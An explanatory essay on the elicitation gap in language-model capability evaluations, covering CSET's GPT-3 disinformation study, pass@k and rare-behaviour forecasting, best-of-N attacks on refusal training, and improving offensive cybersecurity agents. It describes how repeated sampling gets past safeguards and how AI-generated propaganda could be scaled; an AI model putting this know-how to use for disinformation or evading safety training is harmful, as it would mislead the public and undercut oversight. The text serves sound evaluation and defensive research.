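# Why short capability studies of language models may understate what dedicated adversaries can do

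## A 2021 study of GPT-3 and its claim to be a low-end estimate

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. Developers, governments and outside researchers run some of these tests to find out how much a model would help somebody who wanted to cause harm, for example by spreading propaganda or breaking into computers. The testers have limited time, money and skill. A dedicated adversary, meaning a person or group willing to spend sustained time, money and skill on misusing a model, may have more of each. If so, the model can do more in the adversary's hands than it did in the test, and anyone who uses the test result to measure the danger will underestimate it.

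In May 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in which four researchers examined whether GPT-3 could write the content of a disinformation campaign. Russia's effort to interfere in the 2016 American presidential election had used hundreds of people for this kind of work. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could do a good part of it, and that their results were "best viewed as a low-end estimate" of what such systems could offer.

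The study tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Given a piece of writing, called the prompt, it estimates which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until it has produced a passage. Because the model draws each token from a range of likely ones, the same prompt can give a different passage every time, and some passages are much better than others. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Its training text included 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages.

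Users also tell such a model what to do through the prompt. Gwern, a writer who published an early collection of GPT-3 samples, observed that the model could work out a new task from the prompt alone. When the CSET team gave GPT-3 five of the centre's own tweets as a prompt, it wrote more tweets in the same style.

Two people can get very different work out of the same model because so much depends on the input. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a study obtained and the best that a particular adversary could obtain from the same model, so it can be calculated only for a named adversary. Suppose testers get 60 usable messages out of every 100, and a hostile intelligence service could get 85. The gap for that service is 25. For a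 lone amateur who could get only 40, the gap is minus 20, which means the study overstates what he can do.

### How the team worked

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. CSET's biographies of his three co-authors show a fairly strong group for this work. Andrew Lohn was an electrical engineer who had worked at the RAND Corporation. Katerina Sedova had led engineering teams at Microsoft and worked on disinformation for NATO and the US government. Micah Musser was a research analyst with a degree in government. Few malicious individuals could have assembled such a team in 2021, but a state could, and the authors had states in mind, above all China and Russia.

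Knight (2021), in the WIRED article *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers*, reported that the work lasted six months. The figure comes from the press rather than CSET's own summary, and it measures how long the project ran, not how many hours anyone spent improving prompts. Still, six months is long enough that if the results are a low-end estimate, haste is probably not the main reason.

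OpenAI gave the team free access to GPT-3 when the public had none. According to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), vetted researchers used the model through a web page called Playground. OpenAI had also given dozens of start-ups access, and a spokesperson told WIRED that the company reviewed every production use before it went live and had monitoring in place. Outsiders with this kind of access can change the model's inputs and choose among its outputs, but the model itself stays on the company's computers.

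The authors described their approach as a human-machine team. A person writes a prompt, GPT-3 returns text, and the person keeps some of it, discards or corrects the rest, and often rewrites the prompt based on the output. Musser said at an event on the findings that the best results came from "rapidly iterating feedback loops between a human and a model". The study therefore measured what GPT-3 could do with a competent operator. Its main conclusion was that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation but could help them produce far more messages of moderate to high quality.

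### The six tasks

CSET tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in modern disinformation campaigns. The model did best at writing many short messages on one theme, which CSET called narrative reiteration. The team gave GPT-3 a set of tweets that denied climate change, and it produced more of them. CSET concluded that the model "excels with little human involvement" at this task. This is partly because tweets are short, and errors become more likely as a text gets longer, as the researchers acknowledged.

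Narrative seeding is the invention of a new story that might grow into a conspiracy theory. The researchers used QAnon as their model, an American conspiracy theory that began with cryptic posts from an anonymous author who claimed to have inside knowledge of the government. GPT-3 imitated the style easily. According to passages of the report quoted by VICE, QAnon messages are vague and at times nonsensical, so the model's trouble with staying consistent hardly shows. The researchers could judge how closely the texts resembled QAnon's, but for ethical reasons they did not test how potential followers would respond.

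Narrative wedging targets members of a religious, racial or other group with messages meant to divide people or provoke them to act. A person working with GPT-3 wrote credible examples in minutes, and the person's work was mostly building the prompts. GPT-3's drafts contained stereotypes and racist language, which CSET singled out as a particular concern.

GPT-3 had more trouble with longer texts. Narrative elaboration required a medium-length story from a short prompt such as a headline. CSET thought that GPT-3 performed well, though it became consistent only after technical work described below. Extreme headlines kept the stories focused, while neutral ones gave scattered results. Narrative manipulation required GPT-3 to rewrite existing news articles from a new point of view. *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, shows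 an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol rewritten as a sympathetic piece about a saddened president. CSET rated the rewriting as reasonably good but warned that its study of this task was small. A journalist who interviewed Lohn, in an article on CSET's website, was less impressed and thought the results read like new and often vague stories on a similar theme.

It is hard to tell how convincing the longer texts were. GPT-3 wrote an article about the clearing of protesters from Lafayette Park in Washington in June 2020, but the article referred to "Mayor Trump". The researchers removed such mistakes and informally tested the corrected article on their colleagues, most of whom had difficulty deciding whether a person had written it. Lohn later told the Black Hat audience that GPT-3's writing was "basically indistinguishable from what humans write" (Infosecurity Magazine,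 2021). Buchanan was more guarded, telling WIRED that the model did not seem able to reliably produce coherent and persuasive articles much longer than a tweet, and that the team had not shown its articles to volunteers. Both remarks can be true if Lohn meant short texts, or long ones that had been edited.

### What fine-tuning changed

The technical work on narrative elaboration was fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model further on a small, specialised collection of text. This changes the model's parameters slightly, so that it tends to produce similar text whatever the prompt.

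CSET asked GPT-3 to write articles in the style of three outlets: The New York Times, The Epoch Times (an American paper with a strong political slant) and Global Times (a Chinese state tabloid). The researchers built a classifier, a program to tell the outlets apart, and used it to check whether each article matched the intended style. Only 52% of the New York Times imitations did. If the classifier was choosing among the three outlets, blind guessing would score about 33%, so GPT-3 had captured some of the style. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on articles of the kind it was meant to imitate, and the match improved considerably. According to Lohn, this took a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training.

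The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had by then released to the public. It has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but after half an hour of extra training it did better on this measure than GPT-3 did when prompted with a headline. The experiment cannot show how well a fine-tuned GPT-3 would have done, but it is fairly direct evidence that the study's prompted scores were not the best obtainable, at least for style. However, a classifier that recognises newspaper style does not measure whether readers would believe the article, which is presumably what an adversary cares about.

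*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), published the year before, also provides evidence that fine-tuning mattered less for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. McGuffie and Newhouse's centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist manifestos, using a modest rented computer to match the means of a group without state backing. The training took 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting text was convincing, but all of it sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3, they could skip the training. A few examples in the prompt produced text in many formats, and three slanted question-and-answer pairs were enough to turn the model's neutral answers about a conspiracy theory into a believer's. McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that, without safeguards, misuse would probably require little experimentation.

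The two findings support different conclusions. One explanation is that CSET's prompts for the news articles contained little information. A headline shows much less of a newspaper's style than a few complete articles would.

### The survey on Afghanistan and China

Narrative persuasion, the last of the six tasks, was the only task on which CSET measured an effect on readers. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. The team had it tailor some arguments to the reader's political affiliation. People then chose which messages respondents would see. According to CSET's summary, reading five short messages against the sanctions doubled the percentage of respondents who opposed them. Respondents also changed their positions on Afghanistan.

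Breaking Defense, reporting on a talk by the authors, gave a smaller figure for China, saying that readers of the arguments were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. CSET's summary describes a doubling, which is an increase of 100%, and CSET's own wording deserves more weight. The summary gives only the ratio, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. Opposition could have doubled from 10% to 20%, a shift of one reader in ten, or from 30% to 60%, a shift of three in ten. Musser said that there was "a lot of uncertainty about these findings", including how long the effects last. Many respondents may also have had no firm opinion on China sanctions beforehand, and a short message is more likely to sway such people than committed ones.

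### Why the authors called the results low

The CSET researchers wrote that adversaries with no ethical concerns, greater resources and greater technical capabilities would likely be able to use systems like GPT-3 more fully than the study had. Buchanan told WIRED nearly the same thing. Some of these reasons support calling the estimate "low" better than others.

Ethical concerns kept the team from trying its conspiracy texts on the public. Such concerns would not stop an adversary, but without that test nobody knows how well the texts would have worked. They might have spread widely, or everyone might have ignored them. The study therefore gives no estimate of their effect on the public, low or otherwise.

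Greater resources mainly buy volume. CSET's researchers expected adversaries with the right infrastructure to flood the places where people get their information. Lohn and Musser calculated the cost at the prices of the time. The processors needed to run one copy of GPT-3 cost about $50 an hour, and the model wrote a token in about 50 milliseconds, so a message of 30 tokens took 1.5 seconds and cost around two cents. To supply 1% of the traffic on a platform that carries 850 million messages a day, an operator would have to run about 150 copies day and night, at some $65 million a year, and would need 350,000 accounts if each posted once an hour. A government could do this, though a university research centre will not. The extra resources would not make any single message more persuasive than the ones CSET tested, so the estimate is low for quantity but may be quite accurate for quality.

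Producing more messages can help an operator find better ones. Buchanan told Axios (*The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021) that an operator could use GPT-3 to put out many versions of the same message and find out which of them caught on. The CSET team had to guess which messages would persuade, whereas an operator with thousands of accounts can post them all and count the responses.

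The authors judged that deploying a system like GPT-3 was well within the reach of foreign governments, and that training one from scratch would be harder but almost certainly possible. An adversary with its own copy could retrain the model freely, outside OpenAI's monitoring.

### Prompt skill, private data and untested tasks

These reasons describe the adversary, but they do not identify what it could get out of GPT-3 that the researchers could not. A rich and unscrupulous government might still get about the same text from the model as CSET did. Testing the claim requires naming particular things that the study left out or barely touched. Prompt skill, private training data and untested tasks are good candidates. Each is narrower than anything in the study's own statement, and each would need different evidence to settle.

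Prompt skill is the ability to find the input that draws the best performance from a model. To test whether a lack of it lowered the study's results, researchers could keep the model, task and scoring fixed and vary who writes the prompts or how many hours that person has. The study understated GPT-3 if scores keep rising well beyond the effort that CSET made, but not if they level off early or if experienced prompters do no better than the CSET team. In the study, the operator's revisions improved the output, and the choice between a neutral and an extreme headline changed how well the model kept to its subject. Both findings hint that the study understated GPT-3. The Middlebury work hints at the opposite, at least for short extremist texts, where almost any sensible prompt succeeds and skill can add little.

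Private training data here means material that an adversary holds and the developer never trained on, such as a propaganda agency's records of which past messages people shared.

One test is to fine-tune a model on such records and compare it with the same model, well prompted but not fine-tuned, on an outcome the adversary cares about. Fine-tuning matters if it lets the model influence more readers, but not if the two models perform equally well or if putting a few of the same records in the prompt produces the same gain. CSET's half-hour experiment is far from settling this, because it used published news articles, an older model and a measure of style. The question was still open two years later, when *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) listed among its unknowns whether propagandists would do better with models adapted to their purposes than with generic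 ones.

Untested tasks are uses of the model that the researchers never tried. For example, all six of CSET's tasks end with a finished piece of text, and none involves a conversation with the target. One good result on a new task, with the same model, would confirm that the list was too short. Refuting this is much harder, because the model could fail at any number of other tasks and still succeed at the next one. This factor can therefore make almost any evaluation look like an underestimate, so it deserves weight only when somebody can name the task and say why an adversary would want it done. The other two factors, better prompts and better data, would raise the scores on the tasks that CSET did test, while a new task would leave those scores unchanged and add to the list of things the model can do.

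### The objection that people picked the best outputs

Some readers in 2021 thought instead that GPT-3's abilities were being overstated. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021), which appeared the day after Knight's article, called the research strong but the coverage exaggerated. The site argued that GPT-3 on its own produces sense and gibberish about equally often, and that its tweet-sized texts work only after people curate them heavily, so the selected messages give readers a false idea of what it can do.

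This objection is fair as a description of the survey. People chose the five messages that respondents read, so the survey measured the effect of selected messages, not of GPT-3's average output. Citing the doubling as something GPT-3 achieved by itself overstates the result. The objection is weaker for short messages on a theme, where CSET found that little human involvement was necessary. The Middlebury study gives some independent support, since McGuffie and Newhouse took their printed examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid cherry-picking.

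More importantly, an adversary can also select the best outputs. The CSET researchers expected this and, in a passage that Axios quoted, imagined a campaign whose managers give instructions to a machine, review what it writes and "select the most promising results for distribution". If an operation would run this way, a test without selection would measure output that no competent operator would use. Selection by people is a legitimate part of elicitation, provided that the study reports it and the adversary could do the same.

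The objection still has some force on the question of whether an operation could afford to select the best messages, because selection takes labour. GPT-3 saves a great deal of writing if an operator must read two drafts to find a good one, but it may save none if the operator must read fifty, and the two cents per message would then be the smallest part of the cost. The Next Web similarly argued that troll farms already know which talking points work, and that a simple program can collect popular statements from a radical forum for almost no money. Comparing people who read GPT-3's messages with a control group is therefore of limited use, because it leaves out the messages that an operation would otherwise have written or copied. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) recorded the same doubts from several other commentators, along with calls to compare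 the costs directly. An experiment summarised by Stanford HAI (2024) later compared GPT-3's articles directly with real propaganda.

The CSET team had already picked the best messages, so an adversary's ability to select messages does not by itself make the study's results a low-end estimate. The adversary would have to select better than CSET did, from a larger pool or with knowledge of how real audiences had reacted.

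### Whether adversaries would choose such a tool

The researchers wrote that adversaries would likely be able to use systems like GPT-3 more fully than the researchers themselves had, "though it is hard to know whether they will choose to do so". They described a future of automated deception as plausible but not inevitable. The low-end claim therefore covers what a capable adversary could get from the model after deciding to make the effort, but not the probability that anyone will decide to.

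Even Lohn, one of the study's authors, had doubts that bear on whether it was a low-end estimate. Lohn was unsure whether many disinformation operators would want long articles, or how many they would need. This makes both the weak results on long texts and the possible gains from fine-tuning less important. On the other hand, GPT-3's tendency to wander from the point and drift towards extreme opinions would make it poorly suited to newspaper work, but CSET considered these faults less serious in disinformation.

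When someone asked at the authors' event whether disinformation campaigns were already using language models, Musser said it would not surprise him, but that such text is difficult to detect and "we don't have a good way to know for sure".

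## When a test result is a lower bound, and how far it can be extrapolated

The CSET researchers called their results low for reasons specific to their study, but a more general argument applies to almost any capability evaluation. Prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training all take time or money, and a model's capability under a stated budget is the best result that any method within that budget would produce. Testers try only some of those methods, so their best result may fall short of the model's capability but cannot exceed it.

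Let M be the set of all methods that fit the budget, and let s(m) be the model's true score with method m. The model's capability is the largest s(m) in M. Testers try only some of the methods in M, so the largest s(m) among those they try can't exceed the capability. An adversary with a bigger budget can use every method in M and possibly better ones, so the best score available to them is at least as high as the capability. Testers can therefore underestimate the capability but not overestimate it. We can't tell from this how large the error is, and it may be zero, since the testers may have already found the best method.

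A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If GPT-3 writes a convincing article once, then some method gets convincing articles out of it at least occasionally. If it writes none, it may be incapable, or nobody may have found the right prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that failures cannot set an upper limit because there is no principled way to tell whether testers got the best out of the model. They cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working through a task. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could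 try repeatedly.

### When the result is too high

A successful test sets a lower bound on what a particular adversary can do only if that adversary could use the testers' methods. CSET had access to GPT-3 when the public had none, so its results were not a lower bound on what an ordinary person could do with the model in May 2021. Evaluators may also use versions of a model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune a model for the task. Someone who can reach the model only through a company's website may be unable to do either. Expertise also matters. A security specialist may see that a model's wrong answer is nearly right and steer it to a working one, where a novice would give up.

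Errors in scoring can also break the bound. Many tests of programming ability count a success when the model's program passes a set of automatic checks, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the checks. A program can pass weak checks and still not work. (Bad checks can also reject correct programs, which makes the result too low.)

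Luck can inflate a result even when the scoring is perfect. Suppose testers try 20 prompts, 50 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The measured rates will scatter around 50%, and the highest of the 20 will average about 63%. A study that reports only its best prompt would overstate the model's performance by about 13 percentage points. Testers can remove this error by running the winning prompt again and counting only the new attempts.

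The real task may also be harder than the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. Testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but not necessarily similar success in real operations, which are different tasks. An operation may require several steps in a row, for instance. A model that completes each of five steps 60% of the time will complete all five only about 8% of the time if it cannot retry a step and the steps are independent.

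### How repeated attempts raise the chance of success

The number of attempts is the easiest part of an adversary's budget to put into a formula. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time somebody tries. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

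pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, can rise with k. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a team that stops after ten attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing any success, while an adversary who makes 500 attempts with the same model and prompt has a 99.996% chance.

The formula also shows how little a short run of failures proves. Suppose testers make 60 attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate p consistent with this result at the usual 95% confidence level is 4.9%, found by solving (1 − p)^60 = 5%. At any higher rate, 60 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. But a model that succeeds in 4.9% of attempts has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once in 200, so the testers' failures are compatible with near-certain success for an adversary who makes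 a little over three times as many attempts. They are also compatible with a model that can never do the task, so the 4.9% should be treated as an upper bound on the success rate rather than a best guess.

If testers see only failures, they need to make more attempts than an adversary would before they can be confident that the adversary is likely to fail. To be 95% confident that an adversary with 200 attempts has less than a 50% chance of succeeding, they would need about 865 failures and no successes. To bring that chance below 5%, they would need nearly 11,700. These figures rise in proportion to the adversary's attempts, so testers need about four times as many attempts as the adversary for the weaker assurance and 58 times as many for the stronger.

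When testers do see some successes, they still have to be careful about how they use them. The obvious method is to put the measured success rate into the formula as p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives answers that are consistently too low, and uses a different estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts made, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. If one of 20 attempts succeeded, a random ten of them include the success half the time, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. Putting 5% into the simple formula gives only 40%. The better estimate works only when k is no larger than n, so it cannot predict what would happen with more attempts than the testers made.

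### Where the formula breaks down

Attempts at a task are often not independent, although the formula assumes they are. If a model lacks a fact that the task requires, the 500th attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and the formula gives too high a figure. It gives too low a figure when an adversary learns from mistakes, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

The adversary must also be able to recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but a propagandist with 500 articles gets no such signal. For writing, then, pass@k measures only the chance that at least one of the k texts is good.

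Finally, the formula leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading defenders to notice and shut the operation down. The adversary then succeeds only 29% of the time, even with no limit on attempts. Repetition helps most against a copy of a model or a piece of software on the adversary's own machine, because defenders can't see the failures there.

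Differences between tasks cause a further problem when testers report only an average. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts across a large set of tasks. It might have a 2% chance per attempt at every task, or a 4% chance at half of them and no chance at the rest. The average is the same, but with enough attempts the model would be expected to solve nearly every task in the first case and no more than half in the second.

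| Attempts at each task | Share solved if every task succeeds at 2% | Share solved if half succeed at 4% and half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The two cases are hard to tell apart after ten attempts at each task, but at 500 attempts their forecasts differ by a factor of two. Whenever success rates vary between tasks, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates success over more than one attempt. An evaluator who expects an adversary to make hundreds of attempts therefore needs separate results for each task.

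When a model attempts a single task repeatedly, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across whole sets of tasks, however, researchers had found much slower improvement, which follows a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference by the wide spread of success rates that real sets of tasks seem to have, with many close to zero. The tasks with very low success rates keep yielding new successes long after the model has solved the easy ones.

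Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this pattern into a forecast in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They studied how often attackers get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. This tests the safeguard more than the model's skill, but the statistics are the same. They describe how success rates vary across requests with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts, N, the share of requests still unsolved is then proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have success rates near zero. If α is 0.4 and 30% of requests are still unsolved after 100 attempts each, about 12% will be unsolved after 1,000.

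Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction (presumably in percentage points), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Either figure is good, but the beta distribution they use doesn't allow for requests that can never succeed, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If half the tasks are impossible, it would eventually be 50 percentage points too high. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values apply only to one set of requests and one attack pipeline. In their experiments, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

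### Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Adversaries can send many different prompts instead of repeating one, and much of the danger then comes from the few that work best. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how effective those few are from a test that includes none of them.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that did not produce the behaviour in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers who can see the probability the model assigns to each token can calculate the chance of a particular response without waiting for it to occur.

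Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. With 1,000 prompts, testers can see what probability the top 1% of prompts exceed, and the top 0.1%, but they want to know the same for the top 0.001%, which would turn up about once in 100,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n, where p is the probability that the top 1/n of prompts exceed. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

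The danger can grow quickly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have at least a 10^−8 chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% at least a 10^−4 chance. A tenfold increase in prompts has then halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the next tenfold increase gives 10^−2 and the one after that 10^−1. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no bad response, while an adversary with 100,000 could expect to find a prompt that works one time in ten.

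Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had one model write 100,000 requests for each substance, measured how Anthropic's Claude models responded, and compared forecasts from small samples with the true maximum in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes.

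The average error across those settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. For an evaluator, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten.

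Most of these results measure the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is a rough proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues sampled actual responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. They also used the forecasts to choose between buying many prompts from a cheap model and buying fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, a modest improvement on the 54% they would have achieved by always making the same choice. Accuracy rose to 79% where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

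The method requires the adversary's prompts to come from the same source as the testers'. Jones and colleagues say that they studied adversaries who do not adapt, and that real ones may change their prompts in response to what the model does. They also did not check any forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. Within those limits, the work is good evidence that a small test can predict what happens when somebody sends many more prompts of the same kind. The fitted line gives no information about what would happen if a state hired specialists to write better prompts.

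### Estimating the misuse that nobody has tried

The forecasts so far cover only tasks that somebody has already thought of testing. Naturalists who count species face a similar problem, because a sample of insects from a forest always misses some of the rare species. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate the chance that the next individual will belong to a species not yet seen in the sample. This estimate, called the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of individuals sampled.

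Suppose a team probes a model 40 times, and each probe reveals one kind of misuse. The team finds 25 kinds, of which ten appear once and 15 appear twice. The chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind is about 10/40, or 25%, because ten of the 40 probes revealed a kind that none of the other 39 did. If the last probe is no different from the others, it had about a one in four chance of revealing a new kind, and the next probe should have a similar chance.

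*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the idea to language models by prompting them repeatedly for the names of mathematical theorems and using a smoothed version of the estimate to work out how many more they know. Including the unseen theorems changed which models ranked highest. A count of what testers have observed can therefore understate some models more than others.

Software security provides the best account of where the estimate fails. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path that an input takes through the software as a species. After 12 hours of fuzzing a common image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about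 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so these figures were also a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input would cause one.

But the ceiling applies only to inputs that this particular fuzzer can generate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, and the estimate will fall towards zero while the flaw remains. Böhme compares such cases to a survey of rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, where many species live that exist nowhere else. The survey will miss all of them, and its own data would not reveal the omission.

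Extrapolation is less reliable when the searcher learns from discoveries, even if the search space stays the same. Böhme's fuzzer kept any input that reached a new path and made variations on it. About six hours into the run, it seemed to be approaching a total of around 3,000 paths, but then discoveries surged, and it ended the week with nearly 5,400. After ten minutes on the same software, Böhme forecast that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the code by minute 15, but the true figure was 83.3%. Most of Böhme's other forecasts were close, and the surges became rarer as the run went on. People who search for ways to misuse a model probably learn from discoveries much more than a fuzzer does. One success may suggest many related ones, so a short study is likely to stop before some of the surges.

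Statisticians can correct for a difference between testers and adversaries if they know what the difference is. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They weight each probe by how often the eventual users would make such a probe, divided by how often the testers did.

The 40 probes above show how much the weights can matter. Suppose that 36 of them asked the model to write a text and revealed six of the kinds that appeared once. The other four put the model into a conversation with a target, which none of CSET's six tasks did, and each revealed a different kind. The chance of a new kind is still 25% for an adversary who also spends 90% of the effort on texts, but rises to about 92% for one who spends 90% on conversations, though four probes are far too few to trust that number. If the testers had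 tried no conversations, they would have had no conversation results to give more weight to. Li and colleagues therefore require that the ratio be known and never exceed a fixed limit. Developers can often estimate it for ordinary users from past records, but outsiders would mostly be guessing for a hostile intelligence service.

Even when the two match, a firm guarantee takes a lot of testing. Li and colleagues developed a rule for when a developer can stop testing, and tried it on records of nearly 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding tools. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average, partly because the true chance fell so slowly from about 15% at the start. They also point out that the rule treats all failures alike. No amount of sampling can rule out a failure that is too rare to detect and harmful enough to outweigh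 everything else.

### Whether evaluators have to outperform attackers

Böhme limits all these estimates to an attacker "with similar or less resources" and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. Barnett and Thiergart reach nearly the same condition for AI by argument alone. Developers often argue that a model is safe from misuse because expert evaluators tried to cause harm with it and could not, so adversaries cannot either. This follows only if the evaluators would have found anything that an adversary would find. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short.

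Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can have things attackers lack, such as models without safety training and the ability to fine-tune, so a less skilled team may still get more out of a model than a more skilled attacker. But this advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the model's parameters secure. An adversary who has downloaded or stolen them has much the same access as the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart expect that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, and outsiders can't easily check this because states keep their abilities secret.

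Taken literally, the condition is stricter than necessary. Matching an attacker is enough, and evaluators who fall short by a known amount can add a margin to their results. Barnett and Thiergart also concede that a capable adversary may not bother to get the most out of a model that is worse than the adversary's own staff, unless the model saves a lot of money or allows attacks on a new scale.

Their claim that failing to find a capability is not strong evidence of its absence depends on how hard people looked. After 60 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be almost 5%, but after 11,700 it could be only about 0.03%. They could fairly reply that these limits apply to one method at a time, and that the next method may work. The GPT-4 Turbo case supports them, since many more attempts with the old scaffold might have gained little. It also shows that evaluators can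 close such a gap themselves, because security researchers at Google built the better scaffold.

The condition is not strict enough in another respect. A model on public release has many adversaries, and the evaluators have to match the most successful of them, who may just have been lucky. If 1,000 groups each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of discovering some dangerous use, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, but an evaluation team as good as any single group would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

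## Experiments that vary prompts, tools and computing budget

The new scaffold that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% shows how large an elicitation gap can be, but it is a single case. Controlled experiments better show how much extra effort usually improves results, and most of them use cybersecurity tasks, where success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag task, the model solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string, which a program then checks. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next without a person's help.

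### Five ways to improve the same agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an adversary could improve an agent on a small computing budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run privately and retrain. Their main tasks came from InterCode CTF, 100 puzzles written for a high school competition. They dropped ten broken puzzles, set aside 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. The unmodified agent, which could send commands to the computer and see the results for up to 20 rounds, solved an average of 58% of the test tasks per attempt.

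Adversaries can improve on this by running the agent again whenever it fails, allowing it more rounds in each attempt, or revising the prompt between attempts based on what went wrong. Before the attack, they can also fine-tune the model on its own successes at practice tasks, or redesign the agent's workflow, the series of steps in which it plans, acts and checks. Wei and colleagues tried all five methods. They allowed no help from human experts or stronger models, so Qwen itself wrote the revised prompts and workflows.

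The budget was eight hours (less than $36) on an H100, a processor common in AI work. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to at least 81%.

In prompt refinement, the model read the record of each failed attempt along with its earlier notes, then wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next prompt ended with these notes, so the model started with some information about what doesn't work. An ordinary retry reuses the same prompt and can easily repeat the same mistake.

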